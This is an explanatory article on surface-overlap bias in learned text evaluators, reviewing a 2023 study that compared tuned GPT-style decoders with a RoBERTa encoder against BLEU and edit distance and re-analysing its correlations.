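# Surface-overlap bias in learned text evaluators: decoder-only language models compared with bidirectional encoders

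## What are learned text evaluators, and what is surface overlap?

A learned text evaluator is a neural model that scores a text for its quality or its similarity to another text. Developers of translation systems, summarisers and chatbots use such models where they once relied on human raters or simple word-counting formulas. These formulas measure surface overlap, the extent to which two texts share the same words or characters in the same order, regardless of meaning. Researchers built learned evaluators largely to avoid this well-known weakness, but it is less clear how far they succeeded. Kasahara and Kawahara (2023), in *Exploring Automatic Evaluation Methods based on a Decoder-based LLM for Text Generation*, found that scores from tuned GPT-style models followed two overlap formulas more closely than scores from a tuned BERT-style model did, and they suspected that one-way attention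 was the cause.

Generated text is hard to score because there is no complete list of correct answers to compare it with. A single sentence, for example, can have dozens of acceptable translations. People can judge the result, but they are slow and expensive. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) collected more than 100,000 segment annotations from professional translators. This was an enormous effort by the field's standards, yet it covered only two language pairs. In *Hy-MT3*, the Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026) reported results for more than thirty translation systems on a test set with 1,056 translation directions. Human raters could not feasibly evaluate that much output, so the team used language models as judges.

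### Candidates, references and human labels

The text being judged is called the candidate. In the classic set-up, a person has also written a reference, which is a good text for the same input (the source), and the evaluator compares the candidate with the reference. Evaluators that are given a reference are called reference-based. Reference-free evaluators are given only the source and the candidate, so they have no reference wording to match.

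Professional translators wrote the references from scratch for the 2025 evaluation task at WMT, the yearly machine translation conference that supplies much of the field's labelled data (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). A year later, WMT (2026) switched to references made by post-editing machine output or by synthetic generation. A reference that began as machine output will probably share more wording with some machine candidates than a fresh human translation would, regardless of how good those candidates are.

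Human labels are scores that people gave to a text or a pair of texts. Developers tune evaluators on these labels, and researchers check evaluators against them. The two labelled tasks relevant here are translation quality and semantic textual similarity.

For translation quality, the older labelling method is direct assessment. A rater places each candidate on a 0–100 scale according to how adequately it expresses the meaning of the reference. The rater needs to know only the target language, which makes crowdsourcing possible. Organisers then standardise the scores by each rater's own mean and standard deviation, as *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (2019) describes, since some raters are stingier than others. (WMT has also run a version in which raters work from the source.)

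Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) bases the score on a list of errors rather than an overall impression. In the scheme Freitag and colleagues chose, a professional translator highlights up to five errors in a segment and labels each with a category, such as accuracy, fluency or terminology, and a severity. A major error adds 5 points, a minor error 1, and a minor punctuation error 0.1, while a segment too garbled to annotate gets 25. The segment's score is the total, averaged over annotators, so 0 is perfect and 25 is the worst possible. Some researchers count the same errors as negative points, which reverses the scale. WMT has since moved mostly to a hybrid, Error Span Annotation, in which raters mark errors without categorising them and then score the segment from 0 to 100 on a slider.

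The two methods can produce very different rankings. On English-to-German output from 2020, one professional human translation ranked last of ten entries under WMT's own 0–100 ratings. Under MQM it ranked third, behind two other human translations and ahead of every machine translation. Individual raters also differ. When ten annotators majoring in English each scored the same 651 translations for *Hy-MT3*, their scores for a single translation had an average standard deviation of 15.57 points out of 100. Freitag and colleagues also repeat a concern from earlier work that people who rate against a reference may mark down correct translations that differ too much from it. If so, the labels already favor surface overlap to some extent before any model learns from them.

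In semantic textual similarity (STS), people rate how close two sentences are in meaning, with no translation involved. On the STS Benchmark, a standard English dataset, the scale runs from 0 for unrelated to 5 for equivalent. Neither sentence is strictly a candidate, because no system is being tested, but an evaluator can treat one as the candidate and the other as the reference and compute the score the same way.

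### BLEU and character edit distance

BLEU, which dates from 2002, counts how many of the candidate's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) also occur in the reference. For each n from 1 to 4 it takes a precision:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_g \min\big(\text{count}_{\text{cand}}(g),\ \text{count}_{\text{ref}}(g)\big)}{\sum_g \text{count}_{\text{cand}}(g)}$$

Here g ranges over the distinct n-grams in the candidate. The minimum in the numerator clips their counts. Without clipping, the candidate "the the the the the" would get a perfect word precision against any reference that contains "the". If the reference contains "the" twice, clipping lowers the precision to 2/5.

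Precision alone would favour very short candidates, so BLEU multiplies by a brevity penalty. With c for the candidate's length in words and r for the reference's:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \ln p_n\Big), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & c \ge r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & c < r \end{cases}$$

If the reference is "The doctor treated the patient" and the candidate is the truncated "The doctor treated the", all four precisions equal 1 and the penalty is $e^{1-5/4} \approx 0.78$. The BLEU score is therefore 0.78, which is high for a sentence with no object.

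Character edit distance works below the level of words. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of text x and the first j characters of text y. Then D(i, 0) = i, D(0, j) = j, and

$$D(i,j) = \min\big\{D(i-1,j)+1,\ \ D(i,j-1)+1,\ \ D(i-1,j-1)+[x_i \ne y_j]\big\}$$

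where the bracket is 1 if the two characters differ and 0 if they match. Filling in the table row by row gives the full distance in the last cell. "Doctor" to "patient", for instance, takes 7 edits. A distance goes down as overlap goes up, so anyone who wants a similarity has to flip it, for example by dividing by the longer text's length and subtracting from 1.

Now keep the same reference, "The doctor treated the patient", and compare two complete candidates. Candidate A is "The patient treated the doctor". Candidate B is "The physician cared for the sick man". Ignoring capital letters, the counts come out like this:

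| | A: "The patient treated the doctor" | B: "The physician cared for the sick man" |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 5/5 | 2/7 |
| Matching two-word runs | 3/4 | 0/6 |
| Matching three-word runs | 0/3 | 0/5 |
| Matching four-word runs | 0/2 | 0/4 |
| BLEU, smoothed | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Character edit distance | 14 | 23 |
| 1 − distance / longer length | 0.53 | 0.36 |

The plain BLEU formula gives both candidates 0, because a single zero precision makes the whole product zero. Zeros are common when the formula runs on one sentence at a time, so the software usually smooths them. The BLEU row uses the default smoothing rule of SacreBLEU, a standard implementation, which replaces the first zero count with 1/2, the next with 1/4, and so on.

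Every overlap measure in the table scores A higher than B, even though A has the facts backwards. The only words B shares with the reference are two instances of "the". B has some flaws ("cared for" is looser than "treated", and the reference never gives the patient's sex), but an MQM annotator would presumably mark a minor error or two in B and at least one major error in A. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same problem with the reference "Jane loves Joe". "It is Joe that Jane adores" keeps the meaning, while "Joe loves Jane" uses the same words as the reference but changes who loves whom.

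These cases are contrived. In ordinary text, overlap and quality are correlated to some degree, because competent translators of the same sentence tend to choose many of the same words, and a bad translation often misses them. This correlation is why BLEU stayed in use for so long. It also makes surface-overlap bias hard to identify, because even an evaluator that tracked meaning perfectly would sometimes agree with BLEU.

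### Encoders, decoders and the causal mask

Most learned evaluators run on a transformer, a network that turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector and then revises that vector, layer by layer, with information from other tokens. The revising step is attention. For token i, the network assigns a weight to every token j and takes a weighted average of what those tokens supply:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij} + m_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik} + m_{ik})}$$

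The term s is a relevance score that the network computes from the two tokens' vectors, and m is a mask. In a bidirectional encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa, m is 0 everywhere, so each token can use the tokens before and after it. In a decoder-only model such as GPT, a causal mask sets m to minus infinity whenever j comes after i. The exponential then makes the weight exactly zero, so each token can use only itself and earlier tokens.

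In "The doctor treated the patient", an encoder's vector for "doctor" can carry the information that the doctor did the treating. A decoder's vector for "doctor" can't carry this information, because it is the same in any sentence that opens with "The doctor". In a decoder, only the vector for the final word, "patient", is computed from the whole sentence.

The mask follows from how developers pretrain each kind of model, before any tuning on human labels. An encoder of the BERT type learns by filling in masked words: the training program hides some of the tokens, say "treated", and the network has to recover them from the words on both sides. A decoder learns by predicting the next word at every position. With attention open in both directions that task would be trivial, since the answer would be sitting in the input, and the causal mask removes it. So the two kinds of model differ in their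 attention and in their training task at once. In practice they usually differ in size and training data as well. (A third design, the encoder-decoder, joins a bidirectional encoder to a causally masked decoder; BART is an example.)

### Kinds of learned evaluator

Embedding comparison uses a pretrained model's vectors unchanged. BERTScore, for example, pairs each token in the candidate with the reference token whose vector is most similar, then averages the similarities. Tuned regression further trains the model on human labels to predict a score directly. BLEURT predicts the score from the candidate and the reference, while COMET also uses the source. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that receives instructions and the texts, then writes a score.

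Encoders are no longer as distinct a family of models as they were in 2023. Google built MetricX-25, a regression evaluator introduced in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), by converting Gemma 3, a decoder-only language model, to an encoder-only architecture and then tuning it.

### Kendall's tau

To check an evaluator against human labels, or against BLEU, researchers need a number for how well two sets of scores agree. Kendall's tau looks at every possible pair of items and asks whether both scores put the pair in the same order. With C for the number of pairs in the same order and D for the number in opposite orders, and with no ties,

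$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Suppose people score four translations 90, 70, 50 and 20, and an evaluator scores them 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. Four translations make six pairs. The evaluator reverses the first two translations but orders the other five pairs as people do, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Tau is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average when the scores are unrelated. Without ties, a tau of 0.2 means that the two sets of scores put 60% of pairs in the same order, and a tau of 0.4 means 70%.

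Tau does not depend on the size of the gaps between scores, so it would not change if the evaluator's 0.1 became 0.39. This makes it useful for comparing a 0–100 human scale with a BLEU score or a count of edits.

Ties complicate the calculation. If the evaluator gives 0.4 to both the third and fourth translations, C drops to 4, D stays at 1, and the tied pair counts toward neither. The simplest variant, tau-a, still divides by all six pairs and gives 0.50. The common variant, tau-b, uses a smaller denominator to account for ties and gives 0.55. The treatment of ties matters because they can be common. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, found that 53% of English-to-German pairs had tied MQM scores, mostly because both translations were free of errors. Evaluators also differ widely in how often they give ties. On the same data, COMET-22 tied 1.3% of pairs, while GPT-4 as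 a prompted judge tied 69.6% because it drew its scores from a small set of values.

Deutsch and colleagues give a small example in which tau barely distinguishes an evaluator that makes one mistake from one that makes six. Six translations have human scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. The first evaluator reproduces the four-way tie but swaps the last two translations, so it misjudges 1 of the 15 pairs. The second gives six different scores in rising order, so it misjudges the 6 pairs that are tied in the human scores. Tau-b is 0.78 for the first and 0.77 for the second. Deutsch and colleagues proposed measuring the share of pairs that an evaluator orders correctly or correctly ties, which is 0.93 for the first and 0.60 for the second. WMT adopted a version of this measure for individual segments.

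By that measure, the overlap formulas did surprisingly well in 2025. Averaged over 14 language pairs, Lavie and colleagues report 0.543 for BLEU and 0.554 for chrF, which counts runs of characters instead of words. COMET-22 scored 0.539 and GPT-4.1, as a prompted judge, 0.489, although GPT-4.1 scored highest of all at ranking whole translation systems. The organisers suggest that one possible reason for these results is that they had picked unusually difficult source texts in long segments. The 2026 results, which *Hy-MT3* reprints, are quite different. On a new segment-level measure, a correlation between differences in score, Gemini 3.6 Flash as a prompted judge scored 0.736, against 0.601 for chrF and 0.610 for COMET-22. A judge that ran on the older Llama 3.3 70B scored only 0.510, below both chrF and a variant of BLEU.

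## What did the experiment comparing decoders with an encoder find?

Kasahara and Kawahara tuned several GPT-style decoders and a RoBERTa encoder on the same human labels. The encoder was more accurate on all four English test sets, although the largest decoder had almost twenty times as many parameters. To find out why, they compared each English evaluator's scores with BLEU and with character edit distance. The idea that one-way attention favours surface overlap is based on this second comparison, which takes up one table and a few paragraphs of an eight-page paper.

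The overlap comparison was a follow-up. The experiment's main aim was to fill a gap in the literature. In 2023, most people who used decoders as evaluators prompted them, while most who tuned an evaluator chose an encoder. InstructScore, a tuned version of the decoder LLaMA, was an exception, but its developers had not compared it with encoders under equal conditions.

### The datasets

The experiments covered two tasks in two languages.

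| Dataset | Task | Human labels | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT20, Chinese to English | Translation quality | MQM | Training and testing |
| WMT21, Chinese to English | Translation quality | MQM | Testing only |
| STS-B (the STS Benchmark) | Sentence similarity | Similarity ratings | Training and testing |
| SICK | Sentence similarity | Similarity ratings | Testing only |
| WMT20, English to Japanese | Translation quality | Direct assessment | Training and testing |
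| JSTS | Sentence similarity | Similarity ratings | Training and testing |

The English models trained on WMT20 also scored WMT21, and those trained on STS-B also scored SICK, a 2014 dataset built to measure how well models combine word meanings into sentence meanings. WMT21 and SICK therefore test whether an evaluator can handle data from a collection it was not trained on.

The WMT data had no predefined training and test sets, so Kasahara and Kawahara randomly assigned 80% of the data to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing. They do not say whether they kept all translations of a sentence in the same set. WMT collects translations of each sentence from many systems, so splitting by individual translation would put some translations of a sentence in the training set and others, with the same reference, in the test set. An evaluator could then do well partly by memorising which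 sentences were hard to translate.

The results seem consistent with that worry. RoBERTa's Kendall's tau with the human labels was 0.699 on WMT20 but only 0.391 on WMT21. BLEURT-20, an encoder-based evaluator that Kasahara and Kawahara used unmodified, went from 0.345 to 0.323, so WMT21 itself doesn't seem much harder. RoBERTa's drop could also be due to new systems, topics and annotators. Either way, WMT21 better indicates how these evaluators would perform on new translations.

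### How the decoder produces a score

The decoder evaluator compares two texts, either a candidate and its reference or the two sentences of a similarity item. It has no access to the source. The calculation has four steps:

1. The program feeds each text into the decoder separately.
2. For each text, it keeps only the vector that the decoder computes for the last token. Call the two vectors u and v.
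3. It computes their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
4. A one-layer network rescales the cosine to fit the range of the human labels.

With a plain linear layer, the score is

$$\hat{s} = w \cdot \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert} + b$$

where w starts at 1 and b at 0, so that before training the score is simply the cosine. The last step can't affect the results much. Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the scores, and a linear rescaling with a positive w leaves the order alone. Whatever an evaluator of this kind gets right or wrong about the ranking is already in the cosine.

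Kasahara and Kawahara used the last token's vector because the causal mask prevents any earlier token's vector from drawing on the whole sentence. Most translations end with a full stop, so this vector will often belong to a punctuation mark. Based on preliminary experiments, they chose this token over the special end-of-text marker that follows it.

This design is demanding because the decoder has no access to the reference while it processes the candidate. It can't match a particular word to its counterpart or check who did what to whom against the reference. Instead, it has to represent everything relevant about a sentence in one vector before the two sentences are compared.

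Kasahara and Kawahara do not say how RoBERTa read the pair. An encoder can process the texts separately too, but developers often join them into one input, which lets every token of the candidate attend to every token of the reference. The description of RoBERTa's training refers back to the passage on training the decoders, which might mean that both used the same four steps, or only that they shared the data preparation and the loss. If RoBERTa did read the texts jointly, it had an advantage that a decoder could also have had.

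### How they tuned the models

For both tasks, Kasahara and Kawahara rescaled the human labels to between 0 and 1 and trained the decoders to minimise the mean squared difference between predicted score and label. The English decoders were six sizes of the openly available Cerebras-GPT, from 111 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The Japanese decoders, from the company rinna, had between 37 million and 3.6 billion parameters.

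They tuned the decoders with LoRA, which leaves the pretrained weights frozen and trains small added matrices. For a frozen weight matrix W, the tuned model uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

where B has r columns and A has r rows. The number r is the rank, and it limits how complicated the change to W can be. Kasahara and Kawahara set r to 4 and α to 32. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank of 4 means training 32,768 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.2%.

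RoBERTa-large, with 355 million parameters, was fully fine-tuned, so every weight could change. Both kinds of model trained for ten epochs (passes through the training data). The learning rate was 0.00002 for RoBERTa, and the decoder runs used four values between 0.00001 and 0.0002. Kasahara and Kawahara describe the comparison as "under equal conditions", which is true of the data but not of the tuning method. They chose LoRA for the decoders because earlier work had found it competitive with full fine-tuning while using fewer computing resources.

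Their earlier results suggest that the choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA mattered for sentence similarity. In March 2023, eight months before the English-language paper appeared, the same two researchers and three colleagues at the company LINE published a Japanese forerunner with the same decoder design, *Decoderベースの大規模言語モデルに基づくテキスト生成の自動評価指標* (笠原, 河原 and colleagues, 2023). They tuned four small decoders with each method. On JSTS, full fine-tuning beat LoRA for all four, by 0.019 to 0.040 in Kendall's tau. On English-to-Japanese translation, the two methods stayed within 0.012 of each other, and LoRA was usually slightly ahead.

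One of those decoders, with 336 million parameters, was almost the same size as the Japanese RoBERTa. It scored 0.052 below RoBERTa on JSTS when tuned with LoRA and 0.033 below when fully fine-tuned, so full fine-tuning closed over a third of the gap. Neither paper includes a RoBERTa tuned with LoRA or a fully fine-tuned Cerebras-GPT, so how much of the English gap comes from the tuning method is unknown.

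### Accuracy against human labels

These are the English results for RoBERTa and the largest decoder, as Kendall's tau with the human labels:

| Test set | RoBERTa, 355M | Cerebras-GPT, 6.7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT20 | 0.699 | 0.665 | 0.034 |
| WMT21 | 0.391 | 0.370 | 0.021 |
| STS-B | 0.737 | 0.681 | 0.056 |
| SICK | 0.658 | 0.530 | 0.128 |

If we ignore ties, the WMT20 figures mean that RoBERTa ordered about 85% of item pairs as the human labels did, and the decoder 83%. On SICK, the percentages are about 83% and 77%. The translation gaps are small, and on WMT21 the 1.3-billion-parameter decoder reached 0.383, within 0.008 of RoBERTa. The similarity gaps are harder to dismiss, particularly on SICK.

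The decoder's tau also fell more than RoBERTa's between STS-B, the training dataset, and SICK, by 0.151 compared with 0.079. (Between WMT20 and WMT21 both fell much further, but by similar amounts, 0.295 for the decoder and 0.308 for RoBERTa.) The tuned decoder, which has 6.7 billion parameters, scored 0.530 on SICK. BLEURT-20, which was trained on ratings of translations, scored 0.574, and the cosine similarity of vectors from an OpenAI embedding model, which Kasahara and Kawahara did not tune, scored 0.627. So the decoder's result on SICK was mediocre compared with other methods too, not just with RoBERTa.

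The Japanese results are more mixed. On JSTS, RoBERTa scored 0.729 and the best decoder 0.687. On English-to-Japanese translation, RoBERTa and the 336-million-parameter decoder tied at 0.396, while the two larger decoders scored 0.370 and 0.380.

In the November paper's predecessor, 笠原 and colleagues tuned HyperCLOVA, a GPT-3-like model from LINE with 6.9 billion parameters, and it scored 0.404 on the same translation data, slightly above RoBERTa's 0.396. They concluded that a large enough decoder could beat encoder-based evaluators. The November paper leaves out HyperCLOVA, adds the English datasets and two larger rinna models, and concludes that tuned decoders "perform poorly" next to tuned encoders. The 0.008 lead doesn't prove that HyperCLOVA was better, but leaving it out makes the Japanese results look more favourable to the encoder than they were.

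In the earlier paper, the researchers also argued that similarity ratings have no true right answer, so gains beyond the human level mean little, and that JSTS may be too easy to separate the methods properly. HyperCLOVA's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.909 with the labels, the same as the figure given for human performance, while RoBERTa's had 0.923. The argument is reasonable, and it applies equally to the JSTS gap in the November paper.

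### Correlation with BLEU and edit distance

To explain the lower accuracy, Kasahara and Kawahara took the English evaluators' scores and computed their Kendall's tau with BLEU and with character edit distance. For the same two models:

| Test set | BLEU: RoBERTa | BLEU: 6.7B decoder | Edit distance: RoBERTa | Edit distance: 6.7B decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT20 | 0.126 | 0.181 | 0.394 | 0.441 |
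| WMT21 | 0.127 | 0.205 | 0.511 | 0.522 |
| STS-B | 0.237 | 0.259 | 0.046 | 0.068 |
| SICK | 0.363 | 0.552 | 0.262 | 0.472 |

The edit-distance correlations are positive, so Kasahara and Kawahara presumably reversed the sign to make a higher number mean more overlap. They don't specify whether they divided the distance by text length or which version of BLEU they used, and both choices could change the correlations. Undivided edit distance partly measures length, since long texts have more room for edits, and unsmoothed BLEU would produce many ties at zero on short sentences.

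All six decoders have a higher overlap correlation than RoBERTa on all four test sets and with both formulas, a total of 48 comparisons. For the 6.7-billion-parameter decoder, the gap is much larger on SICK (0.189 with BLEU and 0.210 with edit distance) than on the other three test sets, where it ranges from 0.011 to 0.078.

Most of the evidence therefore comes from SICK. Ignoring ties, the decoder ordered two SICK items the same way as BLEU about 78% of the time, while RoBERTa did so about 68% of the time. The decoder's scores agreed slightly better with BLEU (0.552) than with the human ratings they were supposed to predict (0.530), and the same was true of all six decoders on SICK. RoBERTa's scores were far closer to the human ratings (0.658) than to BLEU (0.363). This contrast is the strongest single result in support of the claim that these decoders relied on shared wording.

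On STS-B, the similarity dataset that the models trained on, the gap is only 0.022 with either formula. The decoder was much closer to BLEU than RoBERTa was on SICK, even though its weights and causal mask were the same for both datasets. Tuning on STS-B may have taught the decoder to discount overlap in that kind of sentence pair but not in SICK's. Or SICK may contain more pairs in which overlap is a poor guide to similarity in meaning. Kasahara and Kawahara do not discuss the difference.

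On WMT21, RoBERTa's scores correlated more strongly with edit distance (tau of 0.511) than with the human labels (0.391), so RoBERTa should not be treated as free of surface-overlap bias. The decoders showed the same pattern more strongly, but the 6.7-billion-parameter model exceeded RoBERTa by only 0.011. The human labels also correlate with both formulas, so no evaluator should be expected to score zero in this table.

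The count of 48 out of 48 is weaker evidence than it sounds because the comparisons are not independent. All six decoders in a column are compared with the same RoBERTa figure, so if that RoBERTa happened to come out of training with a low overlap correlation, all six comparisons would shift in the same direction. The decoders also share an architecture and pretraining data, and BLEU and edit distance measure related things on the same texts. In effect, the table compares one encoder with one family of decoders on four datasets.

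Kasahara and Kawahara report no confidence intervals or repeated training runs. They note that most p-values for the accuracy results were close to 0, but presumably these test whether a correlation differs from zero, not whether two evaluators differ from each other. The standard STS-B test set has 1,379 sentence pairs, so a tau near zero has a standard error of about 0.018 from sampling alone. The STS-B gap with edit distance is 0.022. Since both evaluators scored the same items, some of the error cancels, and the gap could be real. Resampling the test items would give a proper estimate. A gap of 0.2 on SICK is much too large to be sampling noise, although it could still depend on the particular training run.

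### From overlap to one-way attention

The decoders were less accurate than the encoder despite their size. Kasahara and Kawahara considered the direction of attention the most significant difference between the two kinds of model, and hypothesised that "unidirectional attention focuses more on surface word sequences as opposed to bidirectional attention". If so, the decoders' scores should correlate more strongly than the encoder's with BLEU and edit distance, and they did. These correlations tended to be lower for larger decoders, which they took as a sign that larger models capture more of the meaning.

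Kasahara and Kawahara word their findings more firmly in the conclusion than in the abstract. In the abstract, they write that their analysis "suggests" that the decoders focus on surface word sequences "and do not capture meaning". In the conclusion, they write that it "revealed" that the decoders are less accurate because of this focus. Neither claim quite fits the results. A model that did not capture meaning would hardly reach a tau of 0.681 with human similarity ratings on STS-B. The causal claim is that one-way attention causes reliance on overlap and that this reliance lowers accuracy, but they did not test either part separately. They never changed the direction of attention in a model, so any other difference between the decoders and RoBERTa, such as the tuning method, could have produced the same results.

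They could have tested the second part of the claim fairly easily with models they already had. They computed overlap correlations only for English, which left out the English-to-Japanese data, where RoBERTa and a decoder of the same size were equally accurate. If this decoder's scores still followed BLEU more closely than RoBERTa's did, its extra reliance on overlap would not have reduced its overall accuracy, and the explanation for the English accuracy gap would look weaker. If its overlap correlation matched RoBERTa's, that explanation would look stronger, but the case for one-way attention as the cause would not, because this decoder also had a causal mask.

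The paper's limitations section doesn't cover any of this. The only limitation it lists is that the experiments assume a labelled training set, and it refers readers without one to the results for evaluators that were not trained on the target data.

### Publication and reception

Kasahara and Kawahara presented the work in November 2023 at the student workshop of IJCNLP-AACL, a joint conference on language processing held in Bali. The workshop accepted 13 of 29 submissions, according to the Association for Computational Linguistics' *Proceedings of the Student Research Workshop* (2023). Research papers needed a student as first author and could describe completed work or work in progress with preliminary results. The workshop suits a paper like this one, which supports an interesting hypothesis with a single table, and its findings should probably be read as preliminary.

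The experiment seems to have attracted little attention. NLPExplorer, an index of papers in the field, lists no citations for Kasahara and Kawahara, although such indexes miss many citations. The survey *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024) names eight representative projects that fine-tuned language models as evaluators, but not theirs. All eight tuned a decoder to write an assessment, with reasons or a list of errors, instead of comparing two vectors. No one appears to have published a rebuttal or an attempt to repeat the overlap correlations with other models.

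The suspicion about attention spread, though apparently through other papers. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports speculation that the lack of bidirectional attention limits how well decoders turn text into vectors, and credits the idea to three papers from 2024 and 2025.

Later work supports the accuracy result more than the overlap result. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tuned a 210-million-parameter encoder and a 600-million-parameter decoder to decide whether an answer to a question matched a reference answer. Both were trained on the same dataset of about a million examples, labelled by a larger language model. The encoder was more accurate on 12 of 15 tasks. On graduate-level science questions, it was right 93.5% of the time and the decoder 82.0%. The decoder led by one or two points on the other three tasks, two on reading and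 one on arithmetic.

In that experiment the decoder received the question, answer and reference together, so it did not have to compress each text into a separate vector. However, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues gave both models the same compute budget. The decoder was larger and used more computation per example, so it probably saw fewer examples, which limits the comparison. *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) likewise found that fine-tuned encoders graded text more accurately than generative judges on most tasks, though on summarisation Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the lowest error. These findings are about accuracy, and an encoder can be more accurate for reasons unrelated to shared wording.

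## What does a correlation with BLEU or edit distance show?

An overlap correlation shows how similarly an evaluator and an overlap formula rank items, but not why they agree. Human labels correlate with BLEU too, so an unbiased evaluator can have an overlap correlation well above zero. A better test for bias is how far the evaluator's correlation exceeds the correlation between human labels and the same formula on the same items. Kasahara and Kawahara published both correlations but did not compare them. The comparison strengthens their case on SICK and weakens it for edit distance on STS-B and WMT21.

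### Human labels as the baseline

The diagnostic has four steps:

1. Score every test item with the evaluator.
2. Score the same items with an overlap formula, reversing the sign if necessary so that a higher number means more overlap.
3. Compute Kendall's tau between the two sets of scores. This is the overlap correlation.
4. Compute Kendall's tau between the human labels and the overlap formula, and compare the two.

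An evaluator that reproduced the human labels exactly would correlate with overlap exactly as the labels do. On SICK, the labels' correlation with BLEU is 0.354, so zero is the wrong target. An evaluator whose scores had no correlation with BLEU there would miss something that affects people's ratings.

These are the values that Kasahara and Kawahara report, with the labels added:

| Test set and formula | Human labels | RoBERTa | 6.7B decoder | Range of all six decoders |
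|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT20, BLEU | 0.109 | 0.126 | 0.181 | 0.175–0.213 |
| WMT21, BLEU | 0.120 | 0.127 | 0.205 | 0.205–0.231 |
| STS-B, BLEU | 0.244 | 0.237 | 0.259 | 0.259–0.292 |
| SICK, BLEU | 0.354 | 0.363 | 0.552 | 0.545–0.559 |
| WMT20, edit distance | 0.345 | 0.394 | 0.441 | 0.425–0.491 |
| WMT21, edit distance | 0.340 | 0.511 | 0.522 | 0.522–0.615 |
| STS-B, edit distance | 0.089 | 0.046 | 0.068 | 0.058–0.096 |
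| SICK, edit distance | 0.278 | 0.262 | 0.472 | 0.472–0.491 |

RoBERTa's correlation with BLEU was within 0.017 of the human labels' correlation on every test set. On SICK, its correlation with edit distance was also close to the labels'. The decoders' correlations with both BLEU and edit distance on SICK were well above the labels', by almost 0.2 for the largest decoder.

On STS-B, however, all six decoders had a higher correlation with edit distance than RoBERTa did, and all six were closer to the labels' own correlation of 0.089. The higher correlations would count in favour of the attention hypothesis if higher simply meant more biased, but being closer to the labels isn't evidence of more bias. So 6 of the 48 comparisons that seemed to favour the hypothesis don't really support it.

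On WMT21, edit distance correlated much more strongly with the scores from both kinds of model than with the labels. The gap was 0.171 for RoBERTa and 0.182 for the largest decoder. Since RoBERTa is a bidirectional encoder and its gap is almost as large as the decoder's, one-way attention can't be the main reason for the gap.

*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) applies the same comparison to evaluators that check whether a summary is faithful to its source article. It measures overlap by density, which is roughly the average length of the passages that a summary copies from the article. Scores from one evaluator, DAE, had a correlation of 0.76 with density but only 0.38 with human judgments. Density correlated with human judgments about as well as DAE did, so DAE's correlation with density was roughly twice that of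 the human judgments.

### Partial overlap correlation

The gap between an evaluator and the labels is a crude measure because it takes no account of accuracy. An accurate evaluator inherits most of the labels' correlation with BLEU, whereas an inaccurate one should inherit less. Partial overlap correlation adjusts for this. With m for the evaluator, o for the overlap formula and g for the human labels:

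$$\tau_{mo\cdot g} = \frac{\tau_{mo} - \tau_{mg}\,\tau_{go}}{\sqrt{(1-\tau_{mg}^2)(1-\tau_{go}^2)}}$$

This is the standard formula for a partial correlation, with Kendall's tau in place of Pearson's correlation. To interpret it, we can give the evaluator +1 for each pair of items it orders as the labels do and −1 for each pair it doesn't, and do the same for BLEU. If there are no ties, the evaluator's average over all pairs is $\tau_{mg}$, BLEU's average is $\tau_{go}$, and the average product of their values is $\tau_{mo}$. The partial tau is then the Pearson correlation between the two sets of values, so it is high when the evaluator tends to make mistakes on the same pairs as BLEU.

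Kasahara and Kawahara did not calculate partial correlations, so the values here are new arithmetic on their published taus. For the 6.7-billion-parameter decoder on SICK, with BLEU:

$$\frac{0.552 - 0.530 \times 0.354}{\sqrt{(1-0.530^2)(1-0.354^2)}} = \frac{0.364}{0.793} \approx 0.46$$

For RoBERTa:

$$\frac{0.363 - 0.658 \times 0.354}{\sqrt{(1-0.658^2)(1-0.354^2)}} = \frac{0.130}{0.704} \approx 0.18$$

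We can also use the same three taus to calculate how often each evaluator agreed with people when BLEU agreed with them and when it didn't. If we ignore ties, BLEU ordered about 68% of SICK pairs the same way as the labels.

| Evaluator | Correct when BLEU was correct | Correct when BLEU was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 88% | 73% |
| 6.7B decoder | 90% | 48% |

The decoder was slightly more accurate than RoBERTa on the pairs that BLEU ordered correctly, but no better than chance on the others. Its entire accuracy deficit on SICK comes from pairs where shared wording suggests the wrong order, as one would expect if reliance on wording were lowering its accuracy. This supports the second half of Kasahara and Kawahara's explanation better than anything they reported, but it is not evidence about attention.

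Edit distance on WMT21 gives a very different result. The partial correlation is

$$\frac{0.522 - 0.370 \times 0.340}{\sqrt{(1-0.370^2)(1-0.340^2)}} \approx 0.45$$

for the decoder and

$$\frac{0.511 - 0.391 \times 0.340}{\sqrt{(1-0.391^2)(1-0.340^2)}} \approx 0.44$$

for RoBERTa. When edit distance ordered a pair wrongly, the decoder was right only 38% of the time and RoBERTa 41%. Both evaluators shared many of edit distance's mistakes, and to almost the same degree.

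The full set of partial correlations is:

| Test set | BLEU: RoBERTa | BLEU: 6.7B decoder | Edit distance: RoBERTa | Edit distance: 6.7B decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
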